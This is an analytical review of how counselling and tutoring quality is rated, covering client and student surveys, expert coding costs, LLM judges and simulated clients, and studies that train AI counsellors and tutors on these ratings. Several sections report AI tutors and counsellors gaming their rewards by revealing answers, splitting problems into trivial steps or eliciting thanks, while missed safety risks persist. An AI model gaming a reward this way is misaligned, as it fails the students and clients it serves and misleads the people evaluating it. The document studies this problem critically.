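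Gill and colleagues also found that observers using the Framework or CLASS gave English teachers lower scores when their classes had more students from racial or ethnic minorities. Schools had assigned these classes to teachers at random, so the lower scores cannot be explained by weaker teachers getting those classes. Either the observers were biased or the teachers taught those classes differently. An AI developer who compares expert ratings across groups of students could run into the same problem.

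### Which questions to ask

Tripod's specific questions may be one reason schoolchildren's ratings predict learning better than university students' do. A child may find it easier to report whether the class wastes time than to judge how effective the teacher is. But the school and university studies also differ in the students' ages, the tests and the number of classes, so they don't show that the wording made the difference.

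University data suggest that specific wording isn't enough to make ratings predict learning. Kenneth Feldman's 1989 analysis found that achievement had a correlation of .57 with ratings of the instructor's preparation and course organization, and .56 with ratings of clarity. After correcting for small studies, Uttl and colleagues estimated these correlations at .05 and .11. The correlation for students' own view of what they gained from the course fell from .46 to zero. This last estimate comes from 16 studies and is imprecise, but it fits what happened in the Harvard physics classes.

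The MET surveys also included a few questions about students' effort, such as whether they had pushed themselves to understand the lessons, and about whether the class was a happy place to be. Mihaly and colleagues found that effort correlated more strongly than happiness with gains on the state tests in every group (.41 to .57 versus .11 to .37, after correction). The effort score had a reliability of only .15 to .20 in elementary schools, so the corrected correlations there depend heavily on the correction. Even so, a tutor's developer might learn more by asking students how hard they worked than whether they enjoyed the session.

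Tripod's designers tried to avoid measuring popularity, but teachers' overall Tripod scores correlated between .88 and .96 with their scores for student happiness after the same correction. Students seem to be happy in classes they consider well taught, or to describe the teaching favourably when they are happy. Happiness and good teaching go together in ordinary schools, so the survey can predict learning whichever explanation is right, but it would be a poor way to detect a model that made students happy without teaching them.

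The MET scores did not affect anyone's job. A review for NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, urged more caution about the project's claims for student surveys and argued that the project had played down the difficulties of using them in practice. Teachers might go easy on students to get better survey ratings. Thomas Kane, who led the project, warned in Education Next that teachers would also be tempted to put on a show for observers if observations were all that counted.

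### What each rating adds to a test

The project also worked out how much each measure adds to the others. It used a teacher's earlier value-added, survey results and observation scores from one class to predict state-test gains in another. The weights that best predicted those gains were .758 for value-added, .200 for the student survey and .042 for observation.

The weight of .042 may understate the value of what observers saw, because their scores overlapped with the students' answers and were less reliable, and the target was the kind of test on which the survey had the advantage. When Mihaly and colleagues changed the target, the weights changed too. The best formula for predicting observers' scores, for example, relied mainly on earlier observations. In general, the best predictor of a result was an earlier measure of the same kind.

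Equal weights achieved 76% to 87% of the best available correlation on the state tests. On the open-ended tests, they achieved 78% in elementary mathematics and at least 92% in the other groups. Equal weighting is therefore a reasonable choice for someone unsure which test matters most. The project's final report favoured giving test scores one-third to one-half of the total weight, according to CommonWealth Beacon.

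Developers of AI tutors can often test students directly, and these results suggest that testing them is more useful than refining either kind of rating. Ratings would then add information the tests leave out, such as whether students want to come back.

### Ten thousand attempts with an AI tutor

Studies of AI tutors seldom test learning, but they can show how students use the help they get. In *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026) studied 10,235 code submissions from an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. Whenever a student's program failed a test, an AI tutor gave written feedback, and the student could revise the program and try again. The course used one version of the tutor in autumn 2024 and another in autumn 2025. Both ran on GPT-4, but the later version first looked for likely misconceptions from a list written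 by the instructors.

An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, scored the feedback on eight aspects of teaching quality, such as whether the tutor located the mistake and avoided giving away the answer. It also compared each student's program before and after the feedback to identify which sentences of the feedback the student had used and check whether the student had applied them correctly. Students could rate the feedback from 1 (misleading or wrong) to 5 (helpful, with everything fixed), and did so 3,869 times.

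Students were more likely to call feedback helpful if they had used more of it. Holding correct application constant, students who used all the sentences had about 1.5 times the odds of giving a favourable rating as those who used none. Most of the teaching-quality scores had no clear relationship with the ratings, but offering guidance was associated with better ones. In the model that included all the measures, correctly identifying a mistake was associated with worse ratings. Students apparently wanted to know what to do next and were less appreciative of feedback that only told them they had made a mistake.

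Niousha and colleagues conclude that students' use of feedback is more strongly associated with perceived helpfulness than teaching quality is. The association with use was more consistent, but use explained no more of the overall variation in ratings. On a measure of fit that runs from 0 towards 1, the model based on use scored .0047 and the one based on teaching quality scored .0048. Both are nearly useless for predicting how a student will rate a particular piece of feedback. The teaching-quality scores came from GPT-4.1, which agreed only moderately with human raters and judged that nearly all the feedback met most of the criteria, so experts might have found differences that it missed.

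Students' edits are also easy to misread. When the earlier tutor gave away the answer, students correctly applied 68% of the advice they used, compared with 51% when it held the answer back. With the later tutor, they correctly applied 79% and 53%. The researchers think students were copying. Students' ratings were not reliably higher when the tutor gave the answer away, which is mildly reassuring, but the top rating was reserved for feedback that got everything fixed, and supplying the answer is the quickest way to do that. Niousha and colleagues did not test whether students could solve a similar problem alone, so a student who copied the solution counts as much as one who worked it out from a hint.

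## What ratings cost, and the models that stand in for raters

A client can rate a session in about a minute, while a trained coder may need an hour and a half to score 20 minutes of it. Neither clients nor coders can supply enough ratings for training, and money isn't the main obstacle to getting more from clients. Developers therefore often train on ratings predicted by models, frequently for sessions with simulated clients.

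### What 10,000 ratings cost

Clients can usually complete the Session Rating Scale in about a minute, according to the American Counseling Association's *Client based assessment a fast track to better outcomes*. Even so, clients in Rilveria's study left 13% of forms incomplete or missing, and the Berkeley programming students gave ratings for only about 38% of their submissions. Missing forms can bias the results. An analysis from the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy found that clients improved less at sessions where they had not completed the alliance form. The difference was significant at the second and third sessions, and the pattern was the same later, when fewer clients remained. A developer who averages only the completed forms may therefore leave out many of the worse sessions.

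Experts need much more time. *Rate My Therapist* (Xiao, Imel and colleagues, 2015) cites two estimates of the time it takes to code a 20-minute segment of motivational interviewing, including training: 85 minutes and 90 to 120 minutes. *Primary care nurses’ performance in motivational interviewing* reports that, according to the manual for one version of the MITI, coders need more than 40 hours of initial training, probably followed by weekly group practice. The two coders in *A pilot study comparing in-person and web-based motivational interviewing among adults* had 40 hours of training and met weekly. In *The influence of age on brief motivational intervention for unhealthy alcohol use*, two psychologists each coded all 97 sessions and listened to every recording twice.

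Suppose a developer wants ratings of 10,000 sessions, on these assumptions:

- The sessions have already taken place, and every client returns a one-minute form without pay.
- An expert scores one 20-minute segment of each session, which takes 85 to 120 minutes including a share of the training.
- An expert's time costs $50 an hour with benefits. This is an invented round figure, and the cost rises or falls in proportion to it.
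- A working year has 1,920 hours, the figure used in *Implementation fidelity, student outcomes, and cost-effectiveness of train-the-trainer strategies for Masters-level therapists* to turn salaries into hourly costs.
- A panel has six experts, the number needed for a reliability of .80 if they agree only as well as Roth's tutors did.

| Source of the ratings | Hours | Working years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
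| Clients | 167 | 0.1 | Unpaid |
| One expert per session | 14,167–20,000 | 7–10 | $0.7–1.0 million |
| Six experts per session | 85,000–120,000 | 44–63 | $4.3–6.0 million |

Experts spend most of their time listening and coding. Training ten coders for 40 hours each would take 400 hours, while playing every segment twice would take 6,667. Xiao and colleagues note that the cost per session doesn't fall much in large projects, because coders leave and those who stay drift from the standard. Experts can probably read a text chat faster than listen to a recording, so these figures may be too high for a text-based counsellor.

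The clients' figure is low because it leaves out the sessions themselves. At Rilveria's form return rate, a developer would need about 11,500 sessions to collect 10,000 forms, and at the Berkeley students' rate about 26,500. If the developer had to recruit people to act as clients for 50 minutes each, 10,000 sessions would take 8,333 hours, not counting the time to fill in the forms.

Asking counsellors to rate themselves would be cheaper than hiring experts. In *Should We Use Clinician Self-Report to Tailor Implementation Strategies?*, clinicians had half an hour of training and a manual with examples, then reported how much they had used each of 12 CBT techniques. But an earlier analysis of the same trial found that such reports agreed poorly with what observers saw, and other studies have found the same.

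### Why real clients cannot supply the comparisons

Training on real clients' ratings would be difficult even with unlimited money. The group-relative method would need several versions of Ruth's fifth session, but a real Ruth has only one. If the counsellor praises her plan on Monday and a different version of him questions it on Tuesday, she will remember the first conversation during the second, and may already have resigned. An expert can score transcripts of four versions, but each version still needs a client to take part in it.

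The developer could compare two finished models by giving each to different clients, if there are enough clients to even out the differences between generous and strict raters. But training makes thousands of small adjustments, and testing each one this way would require its own large group of clients.

People can also act as clients, as psychiatrists did for Google's intake model. But actors remember the earlier version, and a training run would need far more of their time than a test with 120 consultations.

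The ethical objection is harder to overcome. The group-relative method learns by comparing sessions within a group, so some must be worse than others, and early in training most may be poor. This is partly why Huang and colleagues used simulated patients. Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *When Clients Stop Following* that simulated clients reduce the need to involve vulnerable people in large-scale training and testing, but they caution that such clients may rest on simplified or biased assumptions about mental illness.

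### Models that replace expert coders

Researchers were automating expert ratings before large language models existed. Xiao and colleagues used speech recognition to transcribe 200 recorded sessions of motivational interviewing that human raters had scored for empathy. For each thing a counsellor said, their system calculated how likely those words were in a high-empathy session and in a low-empathy one, then averaged the results over the session. Each test used a counsellor whose sessions were not in the training data.

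The system's scores correlated .65 with the human ratings. The raters' own reliability was .60, so even a perfect measure of empathy would correlate only about .77 (the square root of .60) with their ratings, and .65 is close to that limit. But these sessions were easier to tell apart than those a model in training will mostly produce, because all of them had been rated either high or low, with averages of 5.90 and 2.16 on a seven-point scale. The score also depended entirely on wording, so a counselling model rewarded with it could learn the phrases that empathic counsellors use without learning when to use them.

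Language models can now score many more aspects of a session. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) used them to measure therapists' empathy, the rapport between therapist and client, and how much clients disclosed, after checking the scores against those of trained annotators. Therapists' empathy and exploratory questions were associated with more disclosure, but rapport in the previous session was not. Automated scoring makes a study like this affordable but brings back the same-source problem. If the LLM scores warm-sounding conversations high on everything, its empathy and disclosure scores will correlate even if neither empathy nor disclosure affects the other.

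### Predicting what the client would say

Experts rate a recording that a model can also read or hear, but a client's rating depends partly on thoughts that may never appear in the transcript. Li and colleagues tested how well a model could predict clients' ratings. Their model, CARE, reads a whole text session and predicts the client's answer to each of the 12 items on the WAI-SR, with a written reason. It is a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

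Li and colleagues trained CARE on their 793 sessions from the Chinese counselling platform. The 82 clients had given only numbers, so the researchers added a reason for each answer, 9,516 in all. GPT-4o drafted each reason from the transcript and the client's actual rating, and one of two counselling supervisors corrected it. The supervisors were paid about 10,000 RMB each, or roughly 25 RMB per session in total. When they checked a quarter of each other's work, they rated it 4.82 out of 5 for faithfulness to the session and the rating. But the supervisors already knew the ratings when they found these reasons plausible, and no client confirmed them. The researchers acknowledge that CARE may have learned how professionals explain a rating rather than how clients arrive at one.

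To test CARE, the clients were divided into five groups, and CARE predicted each group's ratings after training on the other four. All of a client's sessions stayed in the same group, so CARE could not do well by recognising a client it had trained on. The table shows how closely each source of scores correlated with clients' own ratings.

| Source of the score | Goal | Task | Bond |
|---|---|---|---|
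| Counsellors | .30 | .30 | .22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without extra training | .24 | .36 | .26 |
| GPT-4o | .43 | .48 | .37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | .42 | .49 | .40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on ratings only | .45 | .45 | .44 |
| CARE (trained on ratings and reasons) | .52 | .50 | .46 |

CARE did best on all three, though its lead over GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on tasks was tiny. CARE's true figures may be a little lower, because the researchers saved several versions during training and kept the one that correlated best on the same clients they used to report the result.

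The comparison with counsellors is less impressive than it looks, because the counsellors filled in their own form about how they saw the alliance, and nobody asked them to guess the client's answers. A counsellor who thought the goals were clear, but knew the client disagreed, would count as wrong.

CARE was also much better at ranking sessions than at predicting their exact ratings. Its mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between predicted and actual ratings, was 1.00 for goals, 1.05 for tasks and 0.70 for the bond. Predicting the overall average for every session would have given errors of about 1.04, 1.12 and 0.86. GPT-4o (2.03, 1.62 and 0.97) and the counsellors both did worse than that on all three. Errors in the overall level of the scores matter little to the group-relative method, but a clinic checking whether a client is unhappy should not take these scores literally.

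The bigger problem for training is that the correlations combine differences between clients with differences between one client's sessions. In Rilveria's study, 83% of the variance in clients' alliance ratings came from stable differences between pairs. If the same were true here, a model could reach a correlation of .52 just by estimating each client's usual rating with a correlation of .57 (.57 × √.83 = .52), perhaps from how warmly the client writes. Such a model would be useless for choosing among four sessions with the same client because it couldn't tell them apart. A developer should therefore ask for the correlation within clients before using a predicted rating as a reward.

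CARE's worst mistakes suggest that it gives too much weight to a few pleasant words. One client kept the counsellor waiting ten minutes, apologised for having fallen asleep and thanked the counsellor. CARE treated this as mutual respect and predicted 4.25 for the bond, but the client gave it 1.25. Another client said early on that counselling had helped, then gave shorter and shorter replies. CARE predicted 4.0 for tasks, but the client gave 1.0. A counselling model trained with CARE's predictions as its reward might learn to get clients to thank it.

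CARE doesn't simply favour supportive counsellors, though. Li and colleagues ran it on 2,236 further sessions and examined 300 in which each remark had a label. Predicted ratings were higher when counsellors challenged clients and the clients responded well, and lower when counsellors offered support and the clients responded badly. Support that clients welcomed made no significant difference to the predicted ratings. These are predictions, not clients' ratings, but they suggest that a reward based on predicted alliance might not penalise a counsellor like Ruth's.

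### When a model fills in the client's form

A cheaper option is to give an LLM the questionnaire and ask it to answer as the client. Li and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and the other untrained models in the table, telling each model that it was the client in the conversation. GPT-4o's correlations of .37 to .48 are therefore a direct test of the method, at least for a 2024 model reading Chinese text sessions.

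Lee and colleagues used GPT-4o more extensively in *PSY-STEP*. During training, GPT-4o played the client, and at each turn the counselling model wrote ten possible replies. GPT-4o scored each one for empathy, clarity and whether it followed the treatment plan. The best reply went to the client, and the two best and two worst were used to make training pairs of preferred and rejected replies, 26,576 in all. This method also avoids the limit on real clients, since all ten replies answer the same person at the same moment. But the simulated client responded only to the top-scoring reply, so the scores reflect how good each reply looked rather than how the conversation would have gone after it.

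For the test, GPT-4o played 324 new clients and filled in the Session Reactions Scale for them. The table compares its average answers for the final counselling model with those of the 265 real clients in the study by Řiháček and colleagues.

| Reaction | Real clients of human therapists | GPT-4o answering for simulated clients |
|---|---|---|
| Felt understood or supported | 4.03 | 4.78 |
| Felt empowered or hopeful | 3.27 | 3.74 |
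| Felt relieved | 3.21 | 3.30 |
| Accepted themselves or their situation | 3.63 | 3.56 |
| Felt stuck | 1.96 | 1.91 |
| Felt uncomfortable | 1.73 | 1.71 |
| Felt worse | 1.34 | 1.44 |
| Lacked direction or guidance | 1.51 | 1.58 |

Six of the eight averages are within 0.1 of the real ones. This doesn't show that GPT-4o can stand in for clients, because randomly shuffling the real clients' forms among sessions would match the averages perfectly. GPT-4o would need to give higher scores to the sessions that clients would have rated higher, and Lee and colleagues had no real clients to check this with.

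They also replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 2.0 Flash as both client and evaluator, and it too judged their model better than the main alternatives. The result therefore doesn't depend on preferences specific to GPT-4o, though it could still depend on preferences the two models share. Three experts who compared 150 dialogues also preferred the new model, especially for its choice of strategy. They judged counselling skill on criteria from the CTRS, so their preference supports the claim that the model became a better CBT counsellor but doesn't test the satisfaction scores.

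Until someone compares them with clients' own answers, an LLM's answers to a client questionnaire are a guess at satisfaction. A developer could make this comparison session by session, by asking clients to fill in the questionnaire and giving the LLM transcripts of the same sessions.

### Clients who give in too easily

A simulated client can also make a counsellor look good by cooperating. Qin and colleagues observed that simulated clients often start out resistant but after a few turns agree with whatever the counsellor suggests. A counsellor model that sounds kind then appears to be making progress.

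In one study, simulated clients resist the counsellor because of what they believe. Each client has a set of beliefs, laid out in the kind of diagram that CBT therapists draw, and an instruction to reason through them before replying. The client becomes defensive or changes the subject if the counsellor raises a sensitive topic in a way that confirms its fears, and cooperates if the counsellor's approach eases them. Four CBT experts reviewed 120 dialogues and mostly rated the resistance between 3.4 and 4.2 out of 5 for realism and timing.

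Qin and colleagues then tested 19 counselling models, each with the same 30 resistant clients and with cooperative ones. DeepSeek-v3.2 played the clients and also judged the sessions. General-purpose models scored much higher than specialised ones. On the CTRS, GPT-5.4 scored 9.33 and CAMEL, a specialised counselling model, scored 4.70. All four general-purpose models even scored higher on the CTRS with resistant clients than with cooperative ones.

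The researchers think the judge was rewarding fluency and avoidance. When clients resisted, the general-purpose models mostly explained psychological ideas or asked for information, and seldom addressed the resistance. These models' clients cooperated in more than 70% of turns. A counsellor who avoids painful subjects will have a pleasant session, which an LLM judge may mistake for a skilful one.

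This is plausible, and it fits Kiuchi and colleagues' finding that LLM judges praised tidy, respectful sessions that experts criticised. But the evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. These simulated clients also cooperate when a counsellor handles them well, so cooperation alone can't show avoidance. GPT-5.4's clients resisted in 26% of turns, slightly more than the 23% for one of the researchers' own models, which they credit with addressing clients' resistance.

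The human ratings also can't show whether the LLM judge overrated the general-purpose models, because the four CBT practitioners rated only two existing specialised models and the researchers' own four. Among those six, the model the practitioners rated highest also scored highest with the judge on four of its five counsellor measures, although Qin and colleagues write that the human ratings contradict the judge's rankings. Asking the practitioners to rate GPT-5.4's sessions as well would have been a much better test.

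### Inherited errors and new ones

A model that stands in for raters makes either kind of rating cheap enough for training. It can be more consistent than the people it learned from, because their random errors tend to cancel over many examples, but it also learns any bias they share. A model that learns from clients who are too polite to complain will predict ratings that are too high, and one that learns from CBT supervisors will give lower ratings to other kinds of therapy.

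The stand-in model then adds its own errors. Suppose its predictions correlate .50 with clients' alliance ratings, about as well as CARE's do, and those ratings correlate .25 with outcome. If the predictions contain no other information about outcome, they will correlate with it at only .50 × .25 = .125. Of every 100 clients with above-median predictions, about 54 would have better-than-median outcomes, compared with about 58 if clients' own ratings were used. The model's correlation with outcome could be higher, because a transcript may contain signs of progress that the client's rating doesn't reflect.

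Training the counselling model on the predictions can weaken this correlation further, as flattery did in the earlier example, because the model learns to produce whatever the stand-in overrates, such as polite thanks or a conversation without friction. Only new ratings from real clients or experts would reveal the weaker correlation.

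## Training on expert process ratings

Developers have trained AI counsellors and tutors on expert process ratings, and the models' ratings rose steeply. Huang and colleagues built TherapyGym around the CTRS and used it to raise a small counselling model's score from near the bottom of the scale to just below the usual pass mark in under five hours. But the patients and students in this work were language models, so nobody knows yet whether the training would help real people.

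During training, an LLM judge nearly always gives the ratings instead of an expert. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) describes an exception, in which four counsellors scored three candidate replies at each turn from 0 to 5. Their scores, rescaled to between −1 and 1, were the rewards for training a model to play a resistant client rather than a counsellor.

### Building the judge

Huang and colleagues first collected 116 conversations for experts to rate. In each, one of seven language models of very different ability played the therapist and o3-mini played the patient. Each side wrote five messages, roughly the length of a 10 to 15 minute online session. Two CBT practitioners, both co-authors, watched training videos from the Beck Institute and discussed the CTRS. They then scored the conversations on its 11 skills without knowing which model had played the therapist. They also marked four kinds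 of safety failure: giving medical advice, and failing to address a crisis, abuse or serious difficulty in daily functioning. They produced 993 ratings in all.

Both practitioners scored 23 of the conversations. Huang and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Alpha averaged .52 across the skills, ranging from .23 for guided discovery to .72 for pacing. The reward excluded the two skills with an alpha of .35 or lower, guided discovery and the use of CBT techniques. With only 23 conversations, the margin of error for both was about ±.45. Interpersonal effectiveness was kept with an alpha of .37, so luck may have affected which skills the model was trained on.

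The judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the CTRS descriptions and short examples of each skill in its prompt. Its scores correlated .56 on average with the practitioners' scores, close to the .58 correlation among the practitioners themselves. Some of that agreement probably comes from distinguishing strong therapist models from weak ones, which doesn't help when the same model conducts every session.

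The judge caught 61 of the 71 safety failures that the practitioners had marked, but it also raised 68 false alarms. Huang and colleagues accept the false alarms because missing a real crisis is worse. In training, however, each false alarm also lowers the reward for a session that had no safety failure.

### The reward and the training run

The reward for a session combines the nine remaining skills with the safety failures:

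reward = sum of (skill score / 6) − 0.1 × number of safety failures

Suppose a session scores 4 out of 6 on each of the nine skills. The skills add up to 9 × 4/6 = 6, and a 0.1 penalty for overlooking a suicide risk lowers the reward to 5.9. An extra point for homework would add 0.17, more than offsetting the penalty. That would be an alarming design, but the caption to the training curves suggests that the code may have averaged the skills instead. The skills would then contribute 0.67, and an extra point for homework would add only 0.02, less than the penalty.

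Averaging the skill scores fits the other results better than summing them. Huang and colleagues report that a penalty of 0.2 per safety failure often made the reward negative early in training. The untrained model had about 1.5 safety failures per session, which would lower its reward by 0.30. Its skill scores summed to 1.42 and averaged 0.16, so the penalty would usually have made the reward negative only if the scores were averaged.

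Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and instructed it only to be a professional CBT therapist, colloquial and concise. Gemma3-4B played the patients from written profiles. One profile describes a man who gets excited about building a website, loses confidence and gives up, and who believes he is worthless unless other people approve of him. The patient model was instructed to keep its replies short, hesitate, and reveal deeper concerns gradually. Huang and colleagues used an automated method to expand 106 such profiles to 13,093. They then asked a person to match 40 conversations to ten profiles, and the person matched all of them correctly. This shows that the simulated patients stuck to their profiles, but not that they behaved like real patients.

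For each update, the model held four sessions with each of 16 patients, and the judge scored all 64 sessions. Over 280 updates, the judge scored 17,920 sessions. The run took 4 hours 23 minutes and would cost about $700 at public prices, including $576 for the judge. Having experts score that many 20-minute segments would have cost $1.3–1.8 million at the $50 an hour assumed earlier.

### What improved

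The two practitioners then rated 20 sessions by the untrained model and 20 by the trained one, without knowing which was which. Skill scores in the table range from 0 to 1, and the safety figure is the average rate of the four kinds of failure.

| Measure | Rater | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine CTRS skills | Practitioners | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Nine CTRS skills | LLM judge | 0.16 | 0.59 |
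| Safety failures | Practitioners | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Safety failures | LLM judge | 0.38 | 0.13 |

The usual CTRS pass mark, 40 out of 66, is 0.61 on this scale. The practitioners judged that the trained model still failed to address a crisis in about a fifth of its sessions, down from half.

The conversations changed in line with the scores. The untrained model mostly reassured people. The trained one asked a patient to describe a time when he had thought his work must be perfect and what happened next, which is much closer to CBT. Some of the other examples are less convincing. Huang and colleagues quote an offer to "break this down and offer some perspective" as evidence that the trained model checks what a patient wants from the session, but the offer doesn't ask the patient anything.

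The low starting point also makes the result look better than it is. A model told only to be a CBT therapist may fail to set an agenda and homework within five replies because its instructions don't mention them. Huang and colleagues tested this by using the judge's feedback to improve the instructions without training the model. The judge's average score across all 11 skills rose from .20 to .47 with better instructions and to .61 with training. Better instructions alone therefore produced about two-thirds of the improvement seen with training.

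They also trained a version to imitate human therapists' replies from counselling transcripts. Its average was .14, lower than the untrained model's. One likely reason is that human therapists spread an agenda, several techniques and homework over an hour, so five consecutive replies rarely contain all of them.

Other developers have had trouble with the same method. *The Thinking Therapist* (2025) describes a plan to train a 3-billion-parameter model in acceptance and commitment therapy using rewards from LLM judges. The researchers dropped the plan because of the computing cost and repeated training failures, which they attribute to the model's size and the difficulty of getting a smooth reward. Size can't be the whole explanation, since TherapyGym's method also raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's judge scores from .09 to .29.

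No real client rated TherapyGym's sessions or benefited from them. Expert ratings of technique are only weakly linked to outcomes even in human therapy, so a higher CTRS score is a modest reason to expect clients would do better.

### What the reward leaves out

When Huang and colleagues repeated the training without the safety penalty, the judge found safety failures at a rate of 0.43, compared with 0.13 with the penalty. The average skill score was also slightly lower (0.53 against 0.59). The untrained model's failure rate was already 0.38, so a simpler reading is that training on skills alone left safety about as bad as before, although Huang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to game the skill scores. The CTRS has no item for noticing a suicide risk. A human supervisor would raise a missed risk anyway, but a reward based on the CTRS leaves it out unless someone adds it.

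Dropping two skills, as Huang and colleagues did, raises a similar worry. One of them, guided discovery, was a large part of what Ruth's supervisor admired. It makes sense to leave out a score that two experts can't agree on, because training on it would partly be training on noise. But the remaining reward favours whatever raters can easily agree on, such as whether the therapist set homework. Developers who filter every skill this way could end up with AI counsellors that are good mainly at the most visible parts of therapy.

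In this case the omitted skills improved along with the rest. With a patient simulator not used in training, the score for guided discovery rose from .09 to .71 and the score for use of techniques rose from .08 to .58. This is encouraging because the model had no direct incentive to improve either skill. However, the scores come from the same LLM judge, and a halo effect could have raised them if a clear agenda and warm replies led the judge to rate the other skills more highly.

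### Tutors that give away the answer

Tutoring offers a more obvious shortcut, because a tutor can make sure a student gets the right answer by simply giving it to them. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) weighs a judgement of how the tutor taught against a measure of whether the student could solve the problem.

Their student was Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that could solve each chosen maths problem between 1% and 60% of the time. After a conversation with the tutor of up to 16 turns, the student model tried the problem several times, and the share of correct attempts was its solve rate. Another model judged the whole conversation, twice for giving away the answer and twice for helpfulness, and all four verdicts had to be favourable. The reward was:

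reward = solve rate − λ if any verdict is unfavourable

The developer chooses λ (lambda), the penalty subtracted from the reward when the judge rejects a conversation for bad teaching. Suppose one tutor states the answer and the student then gets every attempt right, while another gives hints and the student gets three out of eight right. The judge rejects the first conversation and accepts the second. With λ at 0.5, the first scores 0.5 and the second 0.375, so training favours giving away the answer. With λ at 0.75, the first scores 0.25, so training favours the hints.

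Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a tutor with 7 billion parameters at several values of λ and tested each version on 500 new problems. A judge from a different model family decided whether the tutor had given away the answer.

| Training | Rise in solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
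| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Judged teaching only | 7.6 | 3.4% |

With no penalty, the tutor gave away the answer nine times out of ten. With a moderate penalty, it did so less often than the untrained tutor and still raised the solve rate by more than twice as much. The figures don't fall steadily as λ increases, so some of the differences between neighbouring rows are probably due to chance.

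The tutor in the last row comes closest to being trained on an expert process rating alone. It seldom gave away the answer, but the student gained less from it than from the untrained tutor. The comparison is a little unfair because some of the student's gain with the untrained tutor came from revealed answers. But other versions also rarely revealed answers and helped the student much more, so a tutor can satisfy a judge of good teaching without helping the student much.

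Tutors trained with a low penalty also took an approach between the two, breaking the solution into steps so small that the student only had to add 2 and 3. The student technically finished the problem, and an inattentive judge could mistake the exchange for guided questioning.

The solve rate doesn't measure learning, because the student model doesn't change. The model rereads the conversation and answers again, so it can copy the answer if the conversation contains it. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a better test would come later and use new problems, and that their study had no real students.

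### Eight criteria at once

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a more detailed rating in *PEARL*. Their judge model scored each tutoring conversation on whether the tutor was accurate and complete, avoided giving away the answer, kept explanations manageable, guided the student with questions, encouraged students to reflect on their thinking, adapted to the student, and gave emotional support. They fine-tuned the judge on 803,000 examples that Gemini-3-Pro had scored and explained.

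The scores then went through several steps before they became a reward:

- If the tutor had not finished teaching the problem, every score became zero. A warm, thoughtful conversation that stopped halfway earned nothing.
- Each score moved to the nearest of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Scores of 0.82 and 0.88 both became 0.9, so the group-relative method could not magnify the small difference between them. (Scores of 0.79 and 0.81 still ended up 0.2 apart.)
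- Longer conversations lost a little of their score.
- The method calculated a separate advantage for each criterion and averaged the eight, so that a criterion with widely varying scores didn't drown out the others.

Chang and colleagues added the length penalty because, without it, conversations had grown from 6.8 to 16.7 rounds during training. A conversation scoring 0.7 that runs five rounds longer than the shortest complete one in its group loses less than 0.01, but when conversations otherwise tie, that loss determines which one training reinforces. With the penalty, the final tutor averaged 6.9 rounds, and its overall score rose slightly, from 92.1 to 92.9 out of 100. Most of the extra rounds had therefore been unnecessary, although the score for guidance fell from 93.3 to 88.6.

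Three kinds of rater compared PEARL with the model it started from and with GPT-5.1, and the results depended heavily on the kind of rater. The teachers saw pairs of complete conversations without knowing which tutor was which. A preference of 50% means a tie.

| Rater | PEARL and its untrained version | PEARL and GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge used in training (0–100) | 92.9 and 79.6 | 92.9 and 91.8 |
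| Gemini-3.1-Pro (0–100) | 84.2 and 69.1 | 84.2 and 85.7 |
| Teachers' preference for PEARL | 66% | 43% |

The training judge, Gemini and the teachers all rated the tutor higher after training. The training judge rated PEARL slightly above GPT-5.1, but Gemini rated it slightly below, and the teachers preferred GPT-5.1 more clearly. We would expect this pattern if PEARL had improved as a tutor but had also picked up some habits that only the training judge rewards. Gemini is not a fully independent check, because a closely related model supplied the training judge's examples.

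The training judge agreed with teachers on 82% of 300 other pairs of conversations. Agreement was 94% when the two conversations differed clearly in quality and 69% when they were close. As the tutor becomes more consistent during training, more pairs are close in quality, so the judge is likely to be least reliable late in training.

### Scoring a single correction

Developers can also train a reward model on people's preferences between two replies. Petukhova and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, did this for replies to a student who has made a mistake in maths. The reward model gives each reply a number, and the difference between the numbers predicts which reply people will prefer:

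probability that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward for A − reward for B))

The probability is 50% if the rewards are equal and 73% if A's reward is one point higher. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit the examples.

Many of the examples came from a checklist that gave the most weight to locating the mistake, offering guidance and being coherent. Its scores didn't always match what people preferred. In one case, a student had worked out 6 times 9 + 2 as 99. A reply that reminded the student to multiply before adding scored 4.55 points, while one that praised the attempt and asked what the student's first step had been scored 3.30. Human annotators preferred the second reply because it left more of the thinking to the student.

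Petukhova and Kochmar therefore added pairs in which Claude Sonnet 4 had rewritten a reply to make it better or worse in one particular way. The best reward model picked the reply that human annotators preferred in 74% of 414 pairs. It had only half a billion parameters, but it did better than two larger general-purpose reward models (64% and 68%) and an earlier reward model for tutoring (69%). The annotators had degrees in computer science or language processing, though, and were not recruited as teachers. Petukhova and Kochmar have not yet used the model to train a tutor, so they have not tested whether a tutor would learn to game it.

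### Learning to please the grader

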